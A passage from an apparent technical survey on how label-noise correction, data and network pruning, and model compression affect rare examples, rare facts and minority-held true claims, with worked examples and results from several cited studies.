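D measures how far the flip rate is from one half, and equals 0.087 at a 30% flip rate. The formula's value shrinks quickly as l grows, so failures concentrate on inputs with few copies. The formula is unreliable for the smallest counts. For a single copy it gives 0.65, but the actual probability that the copy's label is wrong is only 0.30. The table shows the exact probabilities for a 30% flip rate, along with the average accuracy that Liu's model implies.

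| Copies of the input | Probability that most labels are wrong | Accuracy if the model memorizes the labels | Accuracy with loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.216 | 70% | 76% |
| 25 | about 0.02 | 70% | 91% |

With one copy, correction changes nothing, because the model memorizes the only label whether it is right or wrong. With three copies, exactly two labels are right 44% of the time, and correction then raises the chance of a correct answer from 67% to 92%. Exactly one label is right 19% of the time, and correction then lowers the chance from 33% to 8%. In the remaining cases, all three labels agree and correction has no effect.

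The theorems show that correction can harm rare inputs, but if the flip rate is known and below one half, correction helps inputs with three copies more often than it hurts them. Most of the benefit still goes to common inputs. In practice, developers estimate the flip rate and usually use one matrix for the whole data set, although Liu points out that rare inputs may have more wrong labels than common ones because they are harder to recognize.

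Label correction depends on most labels being right, which is not the case for true claims held by a minority. Suppose B is the true answer in the earlier example, where ninety documents give answer A and ten give answer B. A model that memorized the labels would give B 10% of the time. Correction with an assumed flip rate of 30% turns B's share of 0.10 into a negative number, which counts as 0, so the model would never give B. More documents in the same proportions would not help. With 25 copies of an input, correction almost always recovers the majority label, whether or not it is true.

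Other corrections have similar limits. Peer loss, which the same paper analyses, doesn't require the flip rates. It takes the loss on an example and subtracts the loss on a mismatched pair, made of one random input and the label of another:

peer loss = ℓ(prediction for x, label of x) − ℓ(prediction for x₁, label of x₂)

The subtracted term rewards disagreement with labels that are common across the data set, so a model gains nothing from predicting them just because they are common. Liu shows that training with this loss pushes the model towards a fully confident answer. When the two classes are equally common and have equal flip rates, that answer is the majority label among the copies. At a 30% flip rate, this label is right 78% of the time for three copies and 98% for 25, which is better than loss correction. For a single copy, it is right 70% of the time, as before.

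Label smoothing, a more cautious method, mixes each label with a small amount of every other label, so that the model doesn't learn to put all its probability on one annotation. Liu considers it safer for inputs with few copies, since it leaves the correct answer some probability even when the only label is wrong. But smoothing also takes probability away from correct labels. If 20% of each label's weight is spread evenly over two classes, the model gives a singleton's correct answer 90% of the time when the label is right and 10% when it is wrong. At a 30% flip rate, average accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

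### Fewer wrong labels, lower accuracy

Methods that relabel suspect examples can reduce label errors in a data set and still make the model worse. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CARE*, using a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest of the 100 classes had ten times as many pictures as the smallest and half of the labels were wrong. They trained CLIP, an existing model that matches pictures with text, on the noisy labels and on three corrected versions.

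| Labels used for training | Share of wrong labels | Accuracy on rare classes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Noisy labels | 50% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Earlier correction method, first setting | 24% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Earlier correction method, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| CARE | 28% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The earlier method, which treated all classes alike, halved the label error rate, but it left accuracy unchanged in one setting and lowered it by 2.7 percentage points in the other. CARE removed fewer errors but gave the best result of the three corrections, because it focused on correcting the labels of rare classes.

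Part of the drop in accuracy came from a later step. Training on unbalanced data often includes an adjustment that favours rare classes according to how many examples they have. Relabelling examples changes these counts, so the adjustment then favours the wrong classes, or the right ones by the wrong amount. The drop therefore does not directly measure how much correct information the relabelling destroyed, but it does show that the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to whether a cleaning step has helped.

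CARE compares three sources of evidence for each picture: the label in the data, the match between the picture and the name of each class according to CLIP, and the prediction of a version of CLIP trained on the data set. It requires closer agreement among them to count a picture towards a rare class than towards a common one. The match with the class name doesn't depend on the noisy labels, because CLIP learned it from other data. CARE can thus recognize a rare class that is poorly represented in the data set, provided CLIP has learned what that class looks like.

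### Which examples a network forgets first

The best evidence that a method can separate rare examples from wrong ones without outside information comes from Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two equal halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it gets every label there right, including the wrong ones it has to memorize.
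3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
4. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network no longer gives the label it had memorized.

That epoch is the example's second-split forgetting time. It is short for a picture of a crab labelled "lobster", because the second half contains many crabs labelled "crab", and training on them also moves the network's prediction for the mislabelled picture towards "crab". It is longer for a half-hidden lobster of an unusual kind, because the second half contains few pictures similar enough to change the prediction in either direction.

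Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model in which different groups of examples share no informative features. The first half of the data contains one mislabelled example from a common group and one correctly labelled example from a rare group, and neither has a counterpart in the second half. After a suitable amount of training on the second half, the model reverses its answer on the mislabelled example and, with high probability, still gets the rare one right. In simulated data with ten classes, networks also forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, but they never forgot hard-to-learn examples from a well-represented group.

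The usual alternative is to look at how an example behaves during ordinary training, such as how late the network learns it. Networks learn both rare and mislabelled examples late, so that measure mixes the two. To compare measures, Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. They report an AUC of 0.94 for forgetting time and 0.58 to 0.90 for earlier measures.

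That range leaves out one competing measure that appears in the detailed results. The network's confidence in the given label, summed over all of training, scored 0.947, while forgetting time scored 0.938. On CIFAR-100, the number of epochs in which the network got the example right scored 0.899, compared with 0.865 for forgetting time. Combining the order of learning with the order of forgetting scored 0.958 and 0.926 on the two data sets, higher than any single measure on either.

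Forgetting time is therefore not clearly better at finding wrong labels. Its advantage is in which correct examples it flags by mistake, and this barely affects the AUC. If 1% of the correctly labelled examples were rare, a method could rank all of them as more suspect than every mislabelled example and lose at most 0.01 in AUC.

Maini and colleagues examined the mistakes more directly in two further experiments. For the first, they built a long-tailed data set from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. The group "trees", for example, consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The network had to name only the larger group. Within each group, one class kept 500 pictures and the others kept about 250, 125, 64 and 32. They repeated the experiment with 20 random versions of the data set, changing which classes were rare, so that the results would not depend on some classes being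 harder to recognize than others.

The network learned pictures from smaller classes later, with a strong correlation, but forgetting time had almost no relation to class size. A filter based on late learning would therefore have removed many pictures of rare trees, while one based on early forgetting would have treated them much like pictures of common trees.

The second experiment removed examples and retrained the network. With 10% label noise in CIFAR-10, removing the examples that the network forgot first improved test accuracy, while removing those it learned last did little better than removing examples at random. Without added noise, removing the examples forgotten first did less damage than random removal, and removing those learned last did more. The latter result fits Feldman's argument that rare examples are useful.

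The largest gain, up to 10 percentage points, came from cleaning pictures made by an older kind of image generator. With pictures from a newer generator, the gain was under 2 points. In both cases the second half was real CIFAR-10 pictures, so the network was comparing doubtful examples with a trusted set. A pipeline with only one noisy source won't necessarily get the same benefit.

### How far the forgetting test reaches

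Second-split forgetting works well under fairly favourable conditions. The wrong labels in the main tests were random flips, so the second half of the data contained many correct examples that contradicted each one. In one test on real errors, the network continued training on film reviews. Maini and colleagues list ten of the sentences it forgot earliest, and all ten had the wrong label. One of them praised a brilliant work but was labelled negative. These errors were also isolated, and other reviews with similar wording contradicted them.

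The CIFAR-100 experiment did not test very rare examples. A class with 32 pictures has about 16 in each half, so the second round of training still included 16 similar pictures with the same group label, which would help the network remember those in the first half. The evidence for true singletons comes from the simulated data and the linear model, which also predicts that their protection is temporary. If the second round continues indefinitely, the network's answer on the rare example becomes close to a coin toss, so developers have to stop at the right time. They also need a suitable learning rate, the size of each update, because the network forgets almost nothing if the rate is very low and nearly everything if it is very high.

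All the mislabelled examples in the simulation came from common groups, where plenty of evidence contradicted the wrong labels. When a mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, there is no such evidence, so the network would probably forget a misprinted birthday as slowly as a correct one. The method would then keep rare errors along with rare facts.

None of the experiments included disputed claims, in which many examples support a wrong answer. The mechanism suggests the method would fail on them. Suppose each half of the data has 45 documents with the false answer A and five with the true answer B. Training on the second half would push the network towards A and make it quickly forget the B labels it had memorized from the first half. Those five documents would then look like errors.

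In the same study, Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, and the pictures it forgot first included correctly labelled aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against blue sky. Most aeroplanes in the data appeared against the sky and most horses on grass, so the network had come to rely on the background, and the second half of the data reinforced that reliance. The researchers present this as a way to discover that a model relies on a misleading cue. However, a pipeline that automatically deleted whatever the network forgot first would remove the pictures that could correct the problem.

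### Subtracting the loss of a second model

RHO-LOSS also compares two bodies of data, but it uses the comparison to decide what to train on next. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues introduced it in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022). They first train a separate model on held-out data, meaning examples that the main model does not train on. For each candidate example, they then compute

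score = loss of the current model − loss of the held-out model

The main model trains on the examples with the highest scores. An easy example that it has already learned gets a low score because the first term is small. A mislabelled example from a common group also gets a low score, since the wrong label is just as improbable under the held-out model. A high score means that the main model still gets the example wrong but other data makes its label predictable. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing images with noisy labels from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached an accuracy two percentage points higher.

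The score for a rare fact depends on whether the fact also appears in the held-out data. Before either model has learned someone's birthday, both have a loss of about 5.90 on it, so the score is zero. If the held-out data contains a second obituary with the same date and the held-out model has memorized it, that model's loss is close to zero and the score is close to 5.90. RHO-LOSS would select this birthday early, but would rank one missing from the held-out data below almost everything else the model could still learn. It can therefore skip exactly the singletons that second-split forgetting tends to keep.

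The result for the disputed question is less severe than with small-loss selection. Suppose the held-out model has learned the proportions in the data, so its loss is 0.105 on answer A and 2.303 on answer B. A new model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 on both. Subtracting the held-out model's loss from the new model's loss gives a score of 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, so the method selects only documents with A.

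Training on those documents makes the model more confident in A. If its confidence reaches 99%, its loss on B rises to 4.605 and the score for B becomes 2.303, while the score for A falls slightly below zero. The method then selects documents with B until the model's confidence in A comes back down. In this simplified case, RHO-LOSS keeps the minority answer at roughly the 10% it has in the held-out data, whereas small-loss selection would continue to discard it. But the model would still give A as its main answer, even if B is true.

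## Pruning image data sets and pruning networks

Data pruning removes examples before the final training run, while network pruning removes weights or larger parts from a model that has already trained on all the examples. Developers mostly use both to save computation, not to remove errors. Both can lower accuracy on rare kinds of examples while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged, but for different reasons.

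### Keeping the hardest examples

Many data-pruning methods do the reverse of small-loss selection. They drop the examples that a network finds easy and keep the ones it gets wrong. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, ranked examples by a score called EL2N:

EL2N(x, y) = E‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and y is a list with a 1 for the given label and a 0 for every other class. The score is the distance between the two lists after a few epochs of training, averaged over several networks (ten in the main experiments).

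Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for "lobster", 0.05 for "crab" and 0.05 for "shrimp". The score is 0.12 if the label is "lobster" and 1.31 if it is "crab". If the network spreads its probability evenly over the three classes, the score is 0.82 whatever the label. Pictures that the network doesn't recognize therefore rank in the middle. The top contains pictures for which it confidently predicts a class other than the label, either because the label is wrong or because a correctly labelled crab looks like a lobster.

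The ranking is based on the size of each example's gradient, the change in parameters that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. Paul and colleagues prove that dropping an example from one training step can change the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the size of the dropped example's gradient. After a few epochs, EL2N approximates this size. Low-scoring examples therefore have little effect on what the network learns about the others. High-scoring examples may have a large effect, but not necessarily, because their gradients can cancel out.

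Training on the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 gave slightly better accuracy than training on all of it. On CIFAR-100, dropping the lowest-scoring quarter lowered accuracy by about 1%. Accuracy fell sharply under much heavier pruning, and Paul and colleagues suspect that the remaining hard examples no longer covered some sizeable subpopulations.

Paul and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring examples are the most useful. They trained networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, taking that 40% from different ranges of the ranking. The best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring pictures, or 1% of the training set, and it left out more when they randomized a tenth of the labels. The top-ranked pictures tended to be mislabelled, unrepresentative of their class, or taken from odd angles or against unusual backgrounds. A developer who sets the upper cut-off by average accuracy therefore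 discards some rare, correct pictures along with the mislabelled ones. Paul and colleagues cite Feldman's theory as a reason for caution when there is no validation set, a separate set of examples for checking such choices. Even a validation set helps only if it contains the rare kinds of picture.

Pruning for text classifiers raises the same problem. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) group mislabelled examples with rare outliers as examples that can destabilize training. They also found that methods designed to select difficult examples can choose very different ones, so whether a rare example is kept may depend on the method. However, pruning text according to its loss can also help a small language model store more facts.

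### Average and worst-class accuracy

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, measured what data pruning does to each class. They compared random pruning with five other methods:

- EL2N keeps the examples with the largest errors early in training.
- GraNd keeps the examples with the largest gradients.
- Forgetting keeps examples that the network repeatedly learns and then gets wrong again.
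- Dynamic Uncertainty keeps examples whose given label varies most in probability during training.
- CoreSet keeps a selection that covers the range of the network's internal features, without using the labels.

Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy with one type of network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but its strong average came from the easier classes, and it did very badly on the weakest ones. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. Under heavy pruning, it also tended to remove the most images from classes where a network trained on all the data already had low accuracy.

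The other methods did less damage, and several gave slightly more even results across classes than training on the full data set. Their worst-class accuracy was generally highest when they kept 80–90% of the data. An earlier study of EL2N by Pote and colleagues had also found that light pruning improved results on weak classes. One likely reason is that most of these methods remove more examples from easy classes, which shifts the training set towards hard ones. The gaps between classes widened again with heavier pruning.

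Vysogorets and colleagues explain the problem with a simple model in which each example is one number and the classifier is a single threshold. The examples of each class form a bell curve, which is wider for the harder class. In their example, the easy class is centred at −1 and the hard class at 1, with a curve twice as wide. When the classes are the same size, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. Making the easy class half the size of the hard one moves the threshold, and both classes then have an error of 9.1%. The average error, with both classes counted equally, rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

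Removing the most typical examples does not have this effect, even if most of them come from the easy class, because the threshold depends on the examples near it, and these remain in their original proportions. Random removal within each class changes those proportions.

DRoP therefore sets a quota for each class and chooses at random within it. If a developer wants to keep a fraction d of the data, and a preliminary network gets a fraction rₖ of class k right on a validation set, DRoP keeps this share of the class:

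dₖ = d(1 − rₖ) / Z

Z is the average error over the data set. If two classes of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 60%, their errors are 0.1 and 0.4, so Z is 0.25. To halve the data set, DRoP keeps 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. If a class's quota exceeds 100%, the method keeps the whole class and gives the surplus to the other classes.

Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised the accuracy of the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while lowering average accuracy by less than 6%. Using the same kind of class weights in the loss, without removing any data, raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7%. DRoP also gave higher average and worst-class accuracy than EL2N on three unbalanced versions of TinyImageNet, a smaller data set drawn from ImageNet.

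The quotas protect only the categories that a developer has labelled. In the two-class example, a picture that is the only one of its kind in the easy class has a one-in-five chance of surviving. EL2N might have kept it because the network's error on it was high. DRoP can therefore raise accuracy on a hard class while deleting most of the one-of-a-kind pictures in an easy one.

### Images that a smaller network gets wrong

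Network pruning removes parts of the network and leaves the training data unchanged. A common method removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least to the output. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) found that removing many of a network's weights can change overall accuracy little while disproportionately increasing errors on a small subset of images. Pruning harmed performance most on underrepresented features. The affected images tend to be atypical or noisy, and people also find them hard to classify.

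*Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020), the largest study of this effect, covers 120,906 pruned image classifiers from four network designs, eight data sets and seven pruning methods. Each network went through 20 rounds of pruning and retraining, and each round removed 20% of the remaining weights. Paganini then fitted a regression to the accuracy on each class, accounting for the network's accuracy on that class before pruning, the share of weights removed, the data set, the design and the method.

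Classes with fewer training examples or more complex images ended up with lower accuracy than these other factors predicted. The regression explained about 75% of the variation. It is approximate, since accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, but the result, across far more networks, agrees with the finding of Hooker and colleagues.

In one of Paganini's case studies, pruning removed 98.6% of the weights from a network for recognizing handwritten digits, and its average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%. The data set records who wrote each digit, and accuracy on one writer's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. Broad groups of writers, such as high-school students and government employees, had similar average losses. The losses were related to features such as how far a writer's digits tilted. This degree of pruning is extreme, but it shows that accuracy on a style of handwriting can fall sharply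 even when no class or recorded group stands out.

### Why small groups lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper limit on how much pruning can increase a group's loss:

increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · Δ + ½λ · Δ² + smaller terms

Δ is the distance between the original parameters and the pruned ones, so it grows as pruning removes more weights. The other two quantities differ between groups. ‖g‖ is the size of the group's average gradient at the end of training, and λ measures how sharply the loss on the group curves upward as the parameters change.

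Small groups tend to have larger gradients because training minimizes the average loss over all examples. At the minimum, the groups' average gradients, weighted by group size, sum to zero. If one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, the small group's average gradient must be nine times as large as the large group's. Training stops at a point that fits the large group better, and changing the parameters can affect the small group's loss much more.

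The curvature term depends partly on how close the group's examples are to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. For two classes, Tran and colleagues measure closeness as f(1 − f), where f is the probability the model gives to one class. This is 0.25 when both classes are equally probable and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Pruning is therefore more likely to cause errors in groups with many uncertain cases.

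In their experiments, a network classified photographs of faces by ethnicity. White faces made up 42% of the data, and accuracy on them held steady or rose as pruning removed more weights. The category "Others", which made up 7%, started with much lower accuracy and a larger gradient, and its accuracy dropped drastically. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large gradient does not prove that a group will be harmed. Tran and colleagues found more direct evidence when they penalized differences between groups in gradient size and distance to the boundary in the training loss, which largely reduced the uneven harm.

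These image studies provide evidence about rare classes and atypical examples, but they do not test minority opinions, because the correct label of a rare image does not compete with a more common answer for the same image. The mathematics suggests that a minority claim could be sensitive to pruning. In the earlier case of ninety documents with answer A and ten with answer B, a trained model gives A a probability of 0.9. A small parameter change that favours A then raises the loss on B by nine times as much as it lowers the loss on A. A change that favours B has the opposite effect, and the formula does not determine which change pruning will cause.

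### Facts and exact text in language models

Developers often prune language models with methods that try to preserve each layer's output on a sample of text. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) applied one such method, SparseGPT, to models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured what share of the weights could be removed before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. When the models had to answer trivia questions from memory, the limit was 30% on one question set and 40% on another. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the limit rose to 50–60%. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. Pruning therefore damages recall of facts sooner than the ability to use information in the prompt, although these averages don't separate rare facts from common ones.

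Other researchers prune models to stop them from reproducing training text word for word. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that removing more weights further reduces this verbatim recall, but that pruning the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, noticeably raises perplexity.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) largely avoided that problem by selecting which attention heads, the separate units within these layers, to switch off. They gave every head an on/off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. They then gave each pruned model the first 32 tokens of passages that its full version could reproduce, and counted how often it produced the next 32 exactly.

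| Model | Heads removed | Passages reproduced, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Perplexity after removing as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 |

Removing heads at random also reduced verbatim recall, but it damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Removing the selected heads did not cause that damage, at least on Wikipedia text. The perplexity test used different passages from those used to train the switches, but both came from the same collection, which favours the method.

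A model can lose the ability to reproduce a text verbatim and still retain the facts in it, because an exact copy requires every token to be right. If a model picks the correct next token 93% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will reproduce a 32-token passage only about 10% of the time. It could still answer most questions about what the passage says. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that earlier research found substantial factual knowledge in the layers between the attention layers, and their method leaves those in-between layers unchanged.

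Stable perplexity doesn't prove that the facts survive, either, because a much higher loss on a few rare tokens barely changes the average over a long text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test factual recall, which they list as a limitation.

### Rare facts after compression

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*. They tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The methods included pruning and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The main test was PopQA, a set of questions that they divided into three groups by the popularity of the subject. For each group, they calculated the retention rate, which is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original model's.

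Popular facts remained the most accurate group unless compression ruined the model, but rare facts kept a larger share of their original accuracy. With 4-bit quantization, the share each group kept was within 5.3 percentage points of the overall share. These differences were much larger with a form of pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small block, such as two out of four. The share kept was 23 to 40 points above the overall share for rare facts and 4 to 14 points below it for popular ones. On a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, the order of the groups was less consistent.

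Wu and colleagues conclude that compression does not preferentially erase rare knowledge, but their measure counts every correct answer, and some may be guesses. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 rare questions and 40 of 100 popular ones correctly, and 6 correct answers in each group are guesses, such as naming a common occupation. If compression erases half of the facts behind the other correct answers and leaves the guesses unchanged, the model will still answer 8 rare questions and 23 popular ones correctly. Retention would be 80% for the rare group and 58% for the popular group, even though compression erased the same share of stored facts in both groups.

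*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in more than 35 versions of six models. The compressed models usually retained more of their accuracy on C-Eval, which tests broad academic knowledge, than on RoleEval, which tests knowledge about particular roles and which the study uses to represent the long tail. The gap was modest with quantization but wider when pruning removed half of the weights. Because the two tests differ in subject as well as rarity, this is weaker evidence about rarity than a comparison within one set of questions would be.

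Quantization alone seems fairly mild. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, found that it usually reduces factual recall modestly, harms smaller models more, and occasionally improves recall. But a small average change can hide many changes to individual answers. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, even mild compression made 22–35% of the previously correct PopQA answers wrong, though overall accuracy fell by less because other answers became correct. Under mild to moderate compression, median confidence in the newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6, so a user could not rely on low confidence to identify the facts a model had stopped recalling.

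## What ordinary training does with contradictory claims

A filter harms a true claim to the extent that a model trained on the filtered data learns the claim less well than a model trained on all the data. Some claims would be lost either way, like the rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues' model mostly failed to learn even from the full corpus. For disputed claims, the comparison depends on what a model learns from a corpus that gives several answers to the same question.

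### Mathematics problems with a right and a wrong solution

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, so a program could check every answer.

In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, for example expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. A model can learn such a rule once and apply it everywhere, but it has to memorize each random slip separately.

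The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have written for that problem, including those that never appeared in the corpus. The corpus contains one correct and one wrong solution for each problem, so a model that reproduces those frequencies has a share of 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. A higher share means that the model gives the correct solution more weight than its frequency alone would justify.

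| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent rule | Pairwise accuracy, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions, nine percentage points more than their frequency. With a second corpus, made with a different program, the figure was 59.4%.

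Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, so their low shares don't show that they favoured random errors. In a related test with no false solutions in the training data, the correct share should have been close to 100%. It was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest.

The correct share did not exceed 50% at any size against the coherent rule. It was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

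Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. The correct share was 54.5–56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3–50.7% when they followed a coherent rule. Krestnikov also consistently changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance replacing every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs gave the true version the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs.

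These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. But the results give no reason to expect ordinary training to correct a false belief that many documents state in the same way.

### Why pairwise accuracy overstates the effect

Earlier research usually measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. The 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4%, which suggests a strong preference for the truth.

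Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions, the average in the main corpus with random errors. A model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among the wrong ones. Each wrong solution then has a probability of 4.2%, so the correct one wins every pairwise comparison. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends partly on how many wrong solutions a problem has.

Krestnikov estimates that pairwise accuracy overstates the effect about fourfold, because it is 37.4 points above chance while the share is 9.0 points above. Comparing the correct solution's probability with that of the one wrong solution in the corpus gives 77.6%, which overstates the effect about threefold.

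This problem undermined two experiments on why models might favour the truth. Minimizing loss is equivalent to finding a short description of the data, and one correct rule has a shorter description than many unrelated errors. If compression explained why models favour the truth, they should favour it more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe.

The first experiment drew each wrong solution at random from several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the correct share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second experiment used one false rule, which added a number from a table to a product. Lengthening the table from one number to 64 raised the correct solution's share from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared with only the wrong solution in the corpus, but lowered it to 51.3% when it was compared with all the wrong solutions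 the table allowed. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that either experiment is evidence that compression causes the preference.

The second experiment also produced an exception to the main result. A table with only one number is a coherent rule because it always adds the same amount. Yet when the solutions were the same length, the largest model gave the correct one 55.6% of the probability and the smallest gave it 62.6%. The rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why the models favored the correct solution. Models may therefore resist some coherent errors more than others.

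Another experiment suggests that wrong answers do more harm when they are predictable. The wrong answers varied, but a visible digit in each problem determined which one appeared. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the share of correct answers fell to 43–45%, compared with 55–57% when the wrong answers were unpredictable. The models may simply have been less certain, rather than having adopted the false system, because they still gave the correct solution about twice the probability of the wrong one that the digit selected.

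### When errors outnumber the truth

Krestnikov also trained the 86-million-parameter model on corpora in which every correct solution came with two or four different random errors. A model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 33.3% of the probability with two errors and 20% with four. The trained models gave it 44.9% and 36.1%, or 40.9% and 31.4% among solutions of equal length. These figures come from two training runs each, but they suggest that correct solutions keep their modest advantage over random errors even when outnumbered four to one.

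A coherent false rule had the opposite effect. The smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one possible false solution.

The distribution of errors can determine whether a model's most likely answer is the true one. Suppose that 20 out of 100 documents answer a question correctly. If the other 80 are spread evenly over eight different errors, a model that matches frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 20% and each error 10%, so the true answer is the most likely. If all 80 make the same error, the true answer still has a probability of 20%, but the error has 80%.

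Developers often sample answers at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely answers even more likely. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Probability of the true answer | Eight different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (probabilities unchanged) | 20% | 20% |
| T = 0.5 | 33% | 6% |
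| T = 0.25 | 67% | 0.4% |
| T close to 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

If the errors are spread evenly over k alternatives, the truth is the most likely answer whenever its share of the documents exceeds 1/(k + 1). This threshold is about 11% when there are eight different errors, and 50% when all the wrong documents share the same error. A mistake that 80 websites copy from one article counts as a shared error.

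In the corpus with eight errors, the truth is not a minority-held true claim, because no single rival appears in more documents. A loss filter could even help here, since the true answer has a loss of 1.609 and each error has a loss of 2.303, so a threshold of 2 removes all the errors and keeps the truth. If the false documents all shared one error, a loss filter would remove the truth instead, as in the earlier case of ten correct documents against ninety false ones.

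Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) proved more general versions of this result. A model that exactly reproduces a mixture of equally common sources cannot outperform the best of them, because its expected score is their average. At a low temperature, the model can outperform the best source, because picking the most likely answer works like a vote among the sources. Their proofs cover a single source that makes random mistakes, and groups in which each source is reliable on different questions but guesses at random on the rest.

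Zhang and colleagues tested this with models trained on chess games between players rated below a limit. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the moves in its training games varied less, so voting had less random error to remove. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most players share, and the same limitation applies when a model votes over its own answers.

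The example assumes that a model can learn the frequencies accurately, which is harder when there are many answers. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, showed that storing an even spread over k possible next tokens takes roughly k times as much capacity as storing one. It also takes more training steps, and random variation in the training examples distorts the result more. A model might therefore fail to learn that the correct answer is twice as common as each of eight wrong ones, particularly if the question is rare.

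### Style and agreement as cues

Real documents differ in ways that the mathematics corpora were designed to exclude. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, which appeared equally often but in different styles. The model gave a higher probability to facts from newspaper-style text than to those from novel-style text in 63.9% of tests, and to facts from correctly spelled text than to those from badly spelled text in 59.5%.

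To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, nine out of ten additional documents agreed with the first group. For others, there was one biography from each group and no additional documents. The model tended to favour the first group's facts about these people too, so it had learned to favour newspapers that other documents had agreed with about other people.

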